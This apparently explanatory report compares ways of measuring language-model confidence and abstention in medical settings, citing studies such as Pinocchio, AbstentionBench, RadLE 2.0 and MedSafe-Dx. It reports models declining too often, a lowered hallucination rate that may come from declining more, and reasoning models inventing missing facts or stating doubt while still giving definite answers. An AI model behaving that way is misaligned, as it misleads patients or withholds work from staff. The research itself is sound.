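### Five ways to get a confidence score

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Evaluators can prompt the model to put a percentage next to its answer, or show it the answer in a follow-up prompt and ask for a rating. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text, and requires only a few extra tokens or one extra call. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it may have little to do with how often the model is right.

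Users can also estimate confidence from token probabilities, either by averaging them over the answer or by multiplying them into a probability for the whole answer. This takes no extra run of the model, but the provider has to release the probabilities, and many commercial providers don't (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026, *Pinocchio*). The probabilities also depend on wording. If "start amoxicillin today" and "begin amoxicillin now" are equally likely, each can get at most half of the probability, even if the model gives no probability to any other treatment.

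Repeated sampling avoids the need for token probabilities. The user puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how far the answers agree. The simplest measure is the share of answers that went to the most popular option. Entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

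$$R_H = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose option $i$. With five options, the answer sets A, A, A, B, B and A, A, A, B, C both give A a vote share of 60%, but $R_H$ is 0.58 for the first set and 0.41 for the second. For free-text answers, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before computing entropy, so the two sentences about amoxicillin would count as one answer. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation by the number of answers, usually 5 to 20, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

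The model can also check its own answer. It receives the question and its answer and has to reply "True" or "False", and the score is the probability of "True" relative to "False". This takes one short extra call and access to token probabilities. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, self-checking let Qwen-7B answer 46% of science questions at a 10% error rate. Adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens reached 33% without a second call. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the summed score reached 12% and self-checking only 0.3%. The smallest model tested had an AUROC of 0.36 on those questions when it checked itself, meaning it usually scored its wrong answers higher than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when it checks its answer.

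A developer can mark a few thousand past answers as right or wrong and train a separate program to predict which are right. The program may read only the question and the answer, or it may read the model's internal activations, which requires an open model.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or one extra call |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None |
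| Agreement among repeated answers | Text | Usually 5 to 20 full answers |
| Self-check | Token probabilities | One short extra call |
| Trained predictor | Text, or the model's internals | One run of a small program, after labelling and training |

### Ten models, eleven specialties

Testoni and Calixto compared several of these methods using ten open models and 1,810 four-option medical exam questions. Six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, supplied 145 questions each. The other 940 came from five fields that benchmarks usually neglect, such as clinical psychology and laboratory science. The questions were of six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and other. Six of the models were general-purpose, two had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and two had extra training on biomedical text. Each model wrote an answer in its own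 words that included the letter of its chosen option. To compute semantic entropy, Testoni and Calixto sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by letter.

Semantic entropy gave the best scores overall, and the token-probability methods mostly did poorly on both calibration and discrimination. Testoni and Calixto note that Savage and colleagues had already found repeated sampling to be the best method in 2024, using models that are now outdated. The figures for the two reasoning models show the size of the gap:

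| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Trained predictor | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

The trained predictor in the table is a simple linear formula that combines three counts from the model's written reasoning: tokens, questions the model poses to itself, and occurrences of the word "Wait". It needs only one answer per question, and its calibration error is the lowest in the table. That comparison favours it, though, because Testoni and Calixto fitted the formula to marked answers from 40% of the same questions and did not fit the other scores. For s1.1-32B, it also ranked answers no better than the probability of the whole answer,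 which needs no training.

Exact figures for all ten models are available from a second run, which used more random sampling (a temperature of 1 instead of 0.6). The change barely affected the models' ranking, but DeepSeek-R1-70B became less accurate and less well calibrated. All the scores below are based on semantic entropy.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 |
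| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.4% | 0.858 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B (biomedical) | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B (biomedical) | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.2% | 0.708 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 |

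A different model does best in each column. The model with the lowest calibration error got a third of the questions wrong. Llama-3.2-3B had the third-highest AUROC but got 58% wrong, so even if its confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could answer at most 42% of the questions without error. The same limit for s1.1-32B is 84%. A hospital that wants a model to reduce its staff's workload should therefore look at the share of cases the model can answer at a tolerable error rate, since a model can have a high AUROC and still get most questions wrong.

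The scores also varied by specialty and question type. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model in the main run, at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, with an accuracy of about 85%, was better calibrated. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest calibration error in about half of the specialties. On questions about procedures, which were hard for every model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate but had the worst calibration and discrimination. In general, the scores were worse at identifying errors on the question types where models made more of them.

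Testoni and Calixto also tested three OpenAI models. GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed between 88% and 94% in ten of the eleven specialties, while its AUROC ranged from 0.71 in laboratory science to 0.95 in clinical psychology. Some of that range must be chance, because GPT-4.1 missed only six or seven of the 106 psychology questions, and an AUROC based on so few errors is very imprecise. In the eleventh specialty, speech-language pathology, its accuracy fell to 31% and its AUROC to 0.50. The open models all scored close to 25% in that specialty, the rate expected from guessing. These uniformly low scores may mean that part of the answer key is wrong, in which case the AUROC for that specialty is not a valid measure of the confidence scores.

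### Twenty answers to the same case

Han and colleagues tested commercial models on ultrasound quizzes that a Korean medical society publishes for its subscribers, mostly radiologists and trainees. They gave each of four models the 94 cases that had answer options, repeated each case 20 times, and asked the model to state its confidence each time. On the median case, 59% of the subscribers had chosen the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro's majority answer was right in 72% of cases, compared with 68% for GPT-5, 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% for the older GPT-4o.

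Han and colleagues also devised a combined score, which multiplies an option's vote share by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it. If a model chooses option A in 12 of 20 answers with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80% = 48%. The option with the highest score becomes the model's answer.

| Model | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, vote share | AUROC, combined | ECE, first stated confidence | ECE, vote share | ECE, combined |
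|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

Han and colleagues consider the combined score the most reliable of the measures, but the evidence is thin. They devised and tested it on the same 94 cases, as they acknowledge, so it still needs testing on new ones. The 95% interval for GPT-5's combined AUROC runs from 0.668 to 0.866, wide enough to include the model's AUROCs for the other two scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the percentage stated in a single answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the combination of all 20.

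Calibration probably improved partly because the combined score can never exceed the vote share. Lowering an overconfident model's scores brings them closer to its accuracy, whether or not the reduction falls on the right cases. The sample is also too small to measure good calibration precisely. If 94 cases were spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated scores would produce an ECE of about 0.10 by chance, roughly what GPT-5 achieved. GPT-4o's calibration errors are much too large to be due to chance. Its first answers were right 44% of the time, and an ECE of 0.468 suggests that its stated confidence was typically around 90%.

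When asked about the same case repeatedly, the models mostly gave the same answer, even when it was wrong. Taking the majority answer significantly improved only Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 55%. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens to answer a case once, and about 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens to answer it 20 times. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Han and colleagues found that about ten answers were enough for stable results, which halves the cost. Ten answers per case may be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist will read the next day, but would be harder to justify for several hundred patient messages a day.

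### Factual and reasoning tasks

Models' self-ratings are also more informative on some kinds of task than others. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from 38 tasks, ranging from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including its confidence, its ability and the effort the task took. Three other language models then classified the tasks by the kind of knowledge and reasoning each one required.

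Self-ratings predicted success better on tasks that required retrieving facts than on those that required several steps of reasoning. They also predicted it better on tasks with one objectively correct answer than on those that required subjective judgement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for whether a task came from their standard or hard set, and found that difficulty did not explain the gap between factual and reasoning tasks. Among the reasoning tasks, though, success was more predictable on the easier ones.

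The most informative rating also varied by type of task. Confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on factual tasks, while reported effort was usually the best on reasoning tasks, where high effort was a sign of a wrong answer. A developer could therefore ask for an effort rating with almost no extra work. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether these ratings reflect real self-monitoring. The size of the benefit is less certain, because they identified the best rating for each group of tasks after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. The three models that classified the tasks also agreed only moderately with each other.

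The distinction does not always hold. TruthfulQA's questions are largely about facts, yet self-checking failed on most of them. A model can learn a popular falsehood as well as it learns a fact, but ordinary factual tests probably draw mostly on facts it has learned correctly. For a hospital, the distinction suggests that a model's confidence may be more informative when the model looks up a drug's maximum dose than when it uses a patient's symptoms to decide who needs care today. Triage combines reasoning with judgement, and self-ratings did worse on both. None of the 38 tasks was triage, so the hospital would have to test this on its own messages.

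### A trained predictor and a simulated clinic

Hayes and colleagues built their predictor, Pinocchio, for commercial models that return only text. They collected about 32,000 answers to questions from 20 public benchmarks, written by seven models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and marked each one right or wrong. They then trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. On 1,953 answers to questions outside the training set, they compared it with the confidence that models stated themselves:

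| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

The second row uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert the stated percentages into observed success rates. This removed most of the calibration error but left the order of the answers unchanged, so the AUROC stayed at 0.610. The recalibrated scores resemble those of Model A in the earlier example, which were accurate on average but useless for telling patients apart. Anyone choosing by ECE would prefer them to Pinocchio, which is far better at finding the wrong answers.

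Pinocchio's lead depends partly on information that a clinic wouldn't have. Its input can include the names of the benchmark and of the model that wrote the answer, and without these its AUROC fell to 0.813. Part of its AUROC also comes from detecting hard questions. On 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, its average AUROC among answers to the same question was 0.726. This is well above chance, so its predictions also depend on an answer's content.

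The stated percentages came from models that were no longer the newest when the study appeared. Their AUROCs were 0.645 for GPT-5-mini, 0.637 for GPT-5.2 and 0.569 for Qwen3.5. Hayes and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.86 and calibration errors of 0.13 to 0.14 for Pinocchio's judgements of answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. These figures do not measure the four models' own confidence. On 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, a model absent from the training data, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.804.

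Hayes and colleagues also simulated a telehealth service that sends high-scoring answers directly to patients and passes the others to a nurse or physician. They ran the simulation on 1,006 benchmark answers, 55% of which were right. The table shows their percentages as approximate counts.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
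| 0.5 | 594 | 114 | 19.3% |
| 0.6 | 503 | 66 | 13.2% |
| 0.7 | 433 | 45 | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 342 | 26 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 272 | 11 | 4.1% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the service releases 27% of the answers, and 4.1% of those are wrong. The staff receive the other 734 answers, of which about 443 are wrong and 291 are right. The released errors are 1.1% of all 1,006 questions. With 11 errors in 272 released answers, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on their error rate is about 6.6%, assuming Hayes and colleagues fixed the threshold beforehand.

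The table also understates the risk of loosening the threshold. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.8 releases about 70 more answers, and about 15 of those are wrong. The hospital should judge the looser threshold by that error rate of about one in five, not by the rise from 4.1% to 7.7% among all released answers, because the other answers would have been released anyway.

Hayes and colleagues assume that a physician's review costs \$25, a nurse's \$10 and an automatic answer \$0.50. Routing then lowers the total cost from \$25,150 to \$11,654, with 26 wrong answers released automatically. The total doesn't include the harm from those errors. The saving is \$13,496, or about \$520 per wrong answer, so routing loses money if a wrong answer does more than about \$520 of harm on average, even if the nurses and physicians never make a mistake.

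Hayes and colleagues call the table an "illustrative threshold analysis, not a clinical study", and they assumed both the costs and the reviewers' behaviour. The questions come from tests of chemistry, graduate-level science, university subjects, expert knowledge and short factual recall, not from patient cases. Some of the answers may have been in Pinocchio's training data, because Hayes and colleagues list only 478 held-out answers from these five benchmarks.

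In a similar simulation of a financial analysis service, Pinocchio classed 30% of 1,930 answers as reliable, and 4.7% of those were wrong. The questions came from mathematics, reasoning and general-knowledge tests, and three of the five benchmarks used to represent medicine were also used to represent finance. The two simulations show that the routing method works on benchmark questions but offer little evidence about either profession.

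### From exam questions to patients

An exam question contains the information needed to answer it and has a predetermined right answer. A confidence score tested on such questions therefore mostly measures whether the model can find that answer. But a patient may write only "my chest feels tight since this morning", with no age or medical history. The right response may be to ask a question, and a model that scores well on complete cases could be just as confident when the decisive fact is missing.

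Answer options make the measurement easier too. Han and colleagues had to exclude 236 of the 330 quizzes because they had no answer options. Testoni and Calixto could group answers by letter, but a hospital would have to decide whether "see your doctor this week" and "book an appointment in the next few days" mean the same thing. If the grouping is too strict, a model that gives consistent advice will look uncertain. If it is too loose, the score won't reflect differences that matter to the patient.

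Models may also have seen public questions during training, which would make them look more accurate than they are. To check for this, Han and colleagues compared accuracy on cases published before and after February 2025, and found no significant difference. But only 22 cases were from the later period, so they could have detected only a large effect.

Calibration can fail to carry over even between similar sets of questions. Testoni and Calixto used conformal prediction to produce lists of candidate answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They set the cutoff for including an answer on one part of a collection of exam questions and tested it on another. The lists from Llama-3.1-70B contained the right answer for only 85.5% of the test questions and fell short of 90% in all six specialties. With 870 questions, a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

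The problem was larger when Hayes and colleagues applied Pinocchio to four open models whose answers it had not seen in training. It still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its average calibration error was 0.26. A user who relied on its uncorrected probabilities would have set the wrong threshold. Recalibrating it on 100 graded answers from each model reduced the error to between 0.06 and 0.08.

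A hospital could make the same correction using its own cases, but 100 answers are far too few to certify a low error rate among answers above a strict confidence threshold. It would also need the right answer to each message, and clinicians don't always agree on one.

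## Tests that let a model decline to answer

In the benchmark studies in the previous section, the models answered every question, and the evaluators then worked out which answers a threshold would have withheld. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home usually has no such threshold and depends on the model itself to say "I don't know" or ask for the missing fact. A test can measure whether the model does this only if it lets the model decline without marking it down.

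### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that declining is then never the best response. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none, and even a guess with a 1% chance is better than declining. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses gets a higher score than one that declines when unsure. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine graded answers this way. The tenth used a rubric that might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

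Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on tests graded only right or wrong, so guessing persists through the later stages of training that are supposed to remove it. They expect some errors from the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The model could still learn to decline those questions, but right-or-wrong grading discourages it from doing so. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

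Their remedy is to write a confidence target $t$ into the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering. At 90% it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for declining, and at 80% it expects to lose a full point. (For a target of 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

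Earlier tests also penalised errors, but most didn't state the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues think it should be stated, because without it a model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be. When the penalty is stated, one model can score best at every target by answering less often as the target rises. They call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by running the same questions at several targets and comparing the errors. At a target of 90%, no more than about one in ten of the answers the model gives should be wrong.

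The scheme penalizes a harmless slip as heavily as a fatal dose. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and its users. That is a good reason for a general benchmark to use arbitrary targets, but a hospital testing a model for one job can derive the penalty from the relative harms of the possible outcomes.

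### An exam that penalises wrong answers

Doctors in Spain who want a specialist training post sit a national exam, the MIR, that largely determines the order in which they choose. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,552 questions from eight years of this exam. To decide which questions a model should leave blank in a given year's exam, they sorted its answers on the other seven exams into ten groups by confidence and calculated how often the answers in each group were right.

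Leaving questions blank never improved a model's score, because even the least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time. The best model, Gemma-3-27B, answered every question and scored well enough to rank about 1,628th in 2023. At that rank, 43 of the 45 specialties would still have been open to it.

This is weak evidence about whether the models can recognise their own errors, because the penalty is so small. Gemma's net score was 67.7 per 100 questions (right answers minus a third of the wrong ones), so it got about 76 right and 24 wrong. If it had known exactly which 24 to leave blank, it would have gained only 8 points. With a penalty of nine points per error, the same answers would have scored about −142, and the choice of blanks would have mattered most. The models also didn't know the scoring rule, since Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues applied it afterwards, so the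 study tested the models' confidence scores and not their willingness to decline.

Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the correct answers came with at least one clinically unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option, as judged by another language model that compared the reasons with physicians' commentaries. Confidence was no lower on those answers, so a rule that withholds low-confidence answers would not have caught them.

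### Questions that have no answer

On an exam, declining to answer is never as good as knowing the answer, but patients also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total, and covers six situations in which a model should abstain.

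| Kind of question | Why the model should not give a definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, and more detail wouldn't help | "What will be the main cause of death in 2100?" |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Which antibiotic kills the flu virus fastest?" |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | "Which strains are in this winter's flu vaccine?" |
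| Subjective | The answer depends on the person's values | "Is the operation worth the pain?" |
| Underspecified context | The description lacks a necessary fact | "My daughter is three and has a fever. How many millilitres should I give her?" |
| Underspecified intent | It isn't clear what the person wants to know | "Is 100 too high?" |

Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets themselves from standard mathematics and science tests. They kept each original question and added a copy containing only its final sentence, so the model gets each problem both with and without the facts it needs.

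The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A reply counts as an abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or points out what is missing. A small language model classified the replies and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

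Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. The two reasoning models they compared abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate but generally reduced abstention further.

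A related experiment used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made the models decline to answer less often. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, since this kind of training normally gives no reward for declining. However, one series of models is limited support for a claim about the whole field.

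The 24% is also uncertain because it rests on only two open models, s1.1-32B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The hand-labelled sample contained only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so nobody checked how well the small judge handles the longer replies of reasoning models. Testoni and Calixto seem to have tested the same two open models on medical exam questions, where the spread of repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones well. A hospital may therefore be able to detect a model's uncertainty from its repeated answers, even if the model gives a definite answer. That probably works less well when a fact is missing, because a model that invents the same fact every time will look certain.

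Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) made models abstain more often, but they doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty. Changing the prompt is still the easiest option for a hospital to try.

### Radiologists and newer models on the same cases

All the models in AbstentionBench are now several generations old, so its figures are a poor estimate of how a model that a hospital could buy in late 2026 would perform. Two medical tests include newer models.

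The first test comes from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Its original benchmark, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), had 50 difficult scans and ranked participants by diagnostic accuracy. In September 2025, radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro through its web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through its API.

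RadLE 2.0, which followed in 2026, allows "I don't know" and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with every answer. Suvrankar Datta, who leads the lab, told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that the rating counts for the participant if the answer is right and against if it is wrong. On 200 cases, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Ratings of up to 4 on 200 cases add up to at most 800, so the published scale must involve some further conversion. The lab has announced a full scientific paper.

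A different model came first on each of the three main measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, nearly level with the radiologists, while Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on a handover index that combines how reliable a model's answers are, what share of cases it handles alone and how well it passes on uncertain ones. A hospital whose radiologists will read every scan might reasonably choose by accuracy. The handover index is more useful to a hospital that wants the model to report some scans alone, but only if the index weights errors against referrals roughly as that hospital would.

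The scoring rule that Datta described doesn't always reward honest ratings. A participant with probability $p$ of being right who gives a rating of $c$ has an expected score of $c(2p-1)$, so whenever $p$ is above 50%, the highest rating gives the highest expected score. A radiologist who is 70% sure expects 1.2 points from an honest rating of 3 but 1.6 from a rating of 4. Below 50%, the best choice is a rating of 0 or "I don't know". Someone who understood the rule would have no reason to use the ratings in between, so a wrong answer with a rating of 4 may come from trying to maximize the score rather than from overconfidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because participants get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

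The rule also rewards declining only when a model is less than 50% confident, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Few hospitals would let a model report scans alone when it is 55% sure. The Decoder reports that, even by this lenient standard, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. They must have been wrong more often than right on many of the cases they should have declined.

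This was most obvious among open models and models with special medical training, which attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The Spanish exam allows a more controlled comparison, because one of the four models tested on it, MedGemma-27B, is Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that this training made the model less overconfident but also less accurate, and that its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will give a better indication of when it is likely to be wrong.

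The second test, Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, scored 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, but the test could not separate it from the next four models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which scored 68.5 to 71.1. Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6, worse than a policy of escalating every patient. That policy is a useful baseline because a model that can't beat it adds nothing to a service that already has people to escalate to.

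Language models wrote the reference answers for MedSafe-Dx, which also ranks some of those models, so a model could score higher by sharing the answer key's mistakes. A check by clinicians is in progress. Cortico also set some cases aside. In an audit, 27.0% of model answers on those cases were judged unsafe against the reference answers, compared with 14.8% on the cases it kept. The scores therefore make the models look safer with complex patients than they are.

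### Declining too often

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never gives a wrong answer, but a nurse using it in a hospital still has to do all the work. A patient at home with chest pain may not even learn from it that chest pain can be an emergency.

A model that declines every question would get full marks on a test made up only of unanswerable ones. AbstentionBench avoids this by including questions that do have answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were generally right to do so, so the researchers focused on cases where models failed to abstain. But few of those models had been trained specifically to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* cites work that found that models with such training tend to settle at a cautious answer rate.

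The same paper has an example of why a single number can't identify the better model. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks better on "hallucination rate" because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second has higher accuracy over all questions, at 72% compared with 4.95%. The measures disagree because declining counts as an error in accuracy and as a success in the hallucination rate.

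Stating a penalty makes the comparison explicit. The table shows both models' scores on 1,000 questions, assuming that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes.

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Model that answers 5% | Model that answers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 49.5 | 720 |
| 50% | 1 | 49 | 640 |
| 75% | 3 | 48 | 480 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 | 40 | −800 |

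The ranking of the two models reverses at a penalty of about 8.4. The second model is a much better choice for a hospital that considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good, but a hospital that considers it nineteen times as bad should choose the first.

The other fair method is to compare the models at equal coverage, by withholding the second model's least confident answers until it also answers only 5% of the questions. It might then be right 99% of the time too. If so, it is the better model to buy, because the hospital can make it more cautious but can't make the first model answer more questions.

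The Decoder reports that Meta almost halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1, and attributes the drop to the model declining more questions instead of answering them wrongly. A model could achieve the same reduction by declining half of all questions at random. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Muse Spark also led RadLE's handover index, but the hallucination rate alone isn't enough to show this. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, should therefore give the shares of right, wrong and declined answers on the same questions, so that a hospital can calculate the model's score using its own penalty for wrong answers.

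Training a model to decline may not be the best way to get cautious behaviour. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* proposes training the model purely for accuracy and using a separate confidence estimator to decide when to withhold an answer. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, this lowered the average error rate by 1.5 percentage points compared with TruthRL, the abstention training method from the theory section, at equal coverage. That gain is modest, and the method did better than TruthRL in only 17 of the 27 comparisons. The gains over two other training methods were larger, at 8.1 and 9.4 points. A hospital that runs its own confidence threshold therefore has little reason to prefer a model trained to decline, though the model's own tendency to decline still matters for a patient using a chatbot without such a threshold.

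### Trying the tests on patient messages

A good result on one of these tests supports a claim only about when the model defers on similar questions under similar instructions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which used 200 written multiple-choice questions in radiology, warns against applying its rates of dangerous overconfidence to image-based work, free-text reports or other specialties.

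AbstentionBench found that models that abstained almost perfectly on unknowable questions hardly ever abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing context. Messages to a hospital are more likely to leave out a fact than to ask about something unknowable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the later stages of training improved abstention on questions with missing context only to a limited extent.

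A hospital can use the same deletion method. It could take a few hundred past messages that its nurses were able to settle, remove the decisive fact from a copy of each, and give the model both versions. It can measure the model's caution by how often the model declines or asks for the missing fact on the shortened messages, and how much work the model would hand back unnecessarily by how often it declines on the complete ones. The hospital could also run the test with stated confidence targets of 50% and 90% to see whether the instruction has any effect. If the model makes as many errors at 90% as at 50%, the hospital will have to rely on an external threshold.

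Whoever deploys the model also has to decide what counts as declining. Under AbstentionBench's definition, "this is probably a strained muscle, but I can't be certain" could pass as an abstention. But software that forwards a message to a nurse only when the model plainly says "I don't know" would send that reply to the patient, and the nurse would never see the message.

If the nurses would have disagreed about a complete message, a model that declines to answer it may be behaving sensibly, but the test would wrongly count this as excessive caution.

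## Studies of cases on which experts disagree

Doctors often disagree even when given the same complete case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall and only 48% on borderline samples. If a test treats the majority view as the right answer, a model's score is the share of cases on which it agrees with the majority. A competent doctor doesn't always agree with the majority either, so the score means little unless we know what a doctor would score on the same cases.

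### The score an expert would get

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert's answer as a biased coin toss. The reference label is the majority answer, and $p$ is the chance that another expert with the same training would choose it. If three of five radiologists see fluid around the lungs on an X-ray, $p$ is about 0.6. An expert's expected accuracy is therefore $p$. On 100 such cases, an expert would get about 60 right, and the chance of getting 80 or more right is under 2 in 100,000. If $p$ is 0.9, that chance is 99%.

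Someone who answers by tossing a fair coin gets 50% on either test. The expert scores 40 percentage points higher when $p$ is 0.9, but only 10 points higher when $p$ is 0.6.

For findings that few patients have, researchers often report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the reader flags. It equals

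$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

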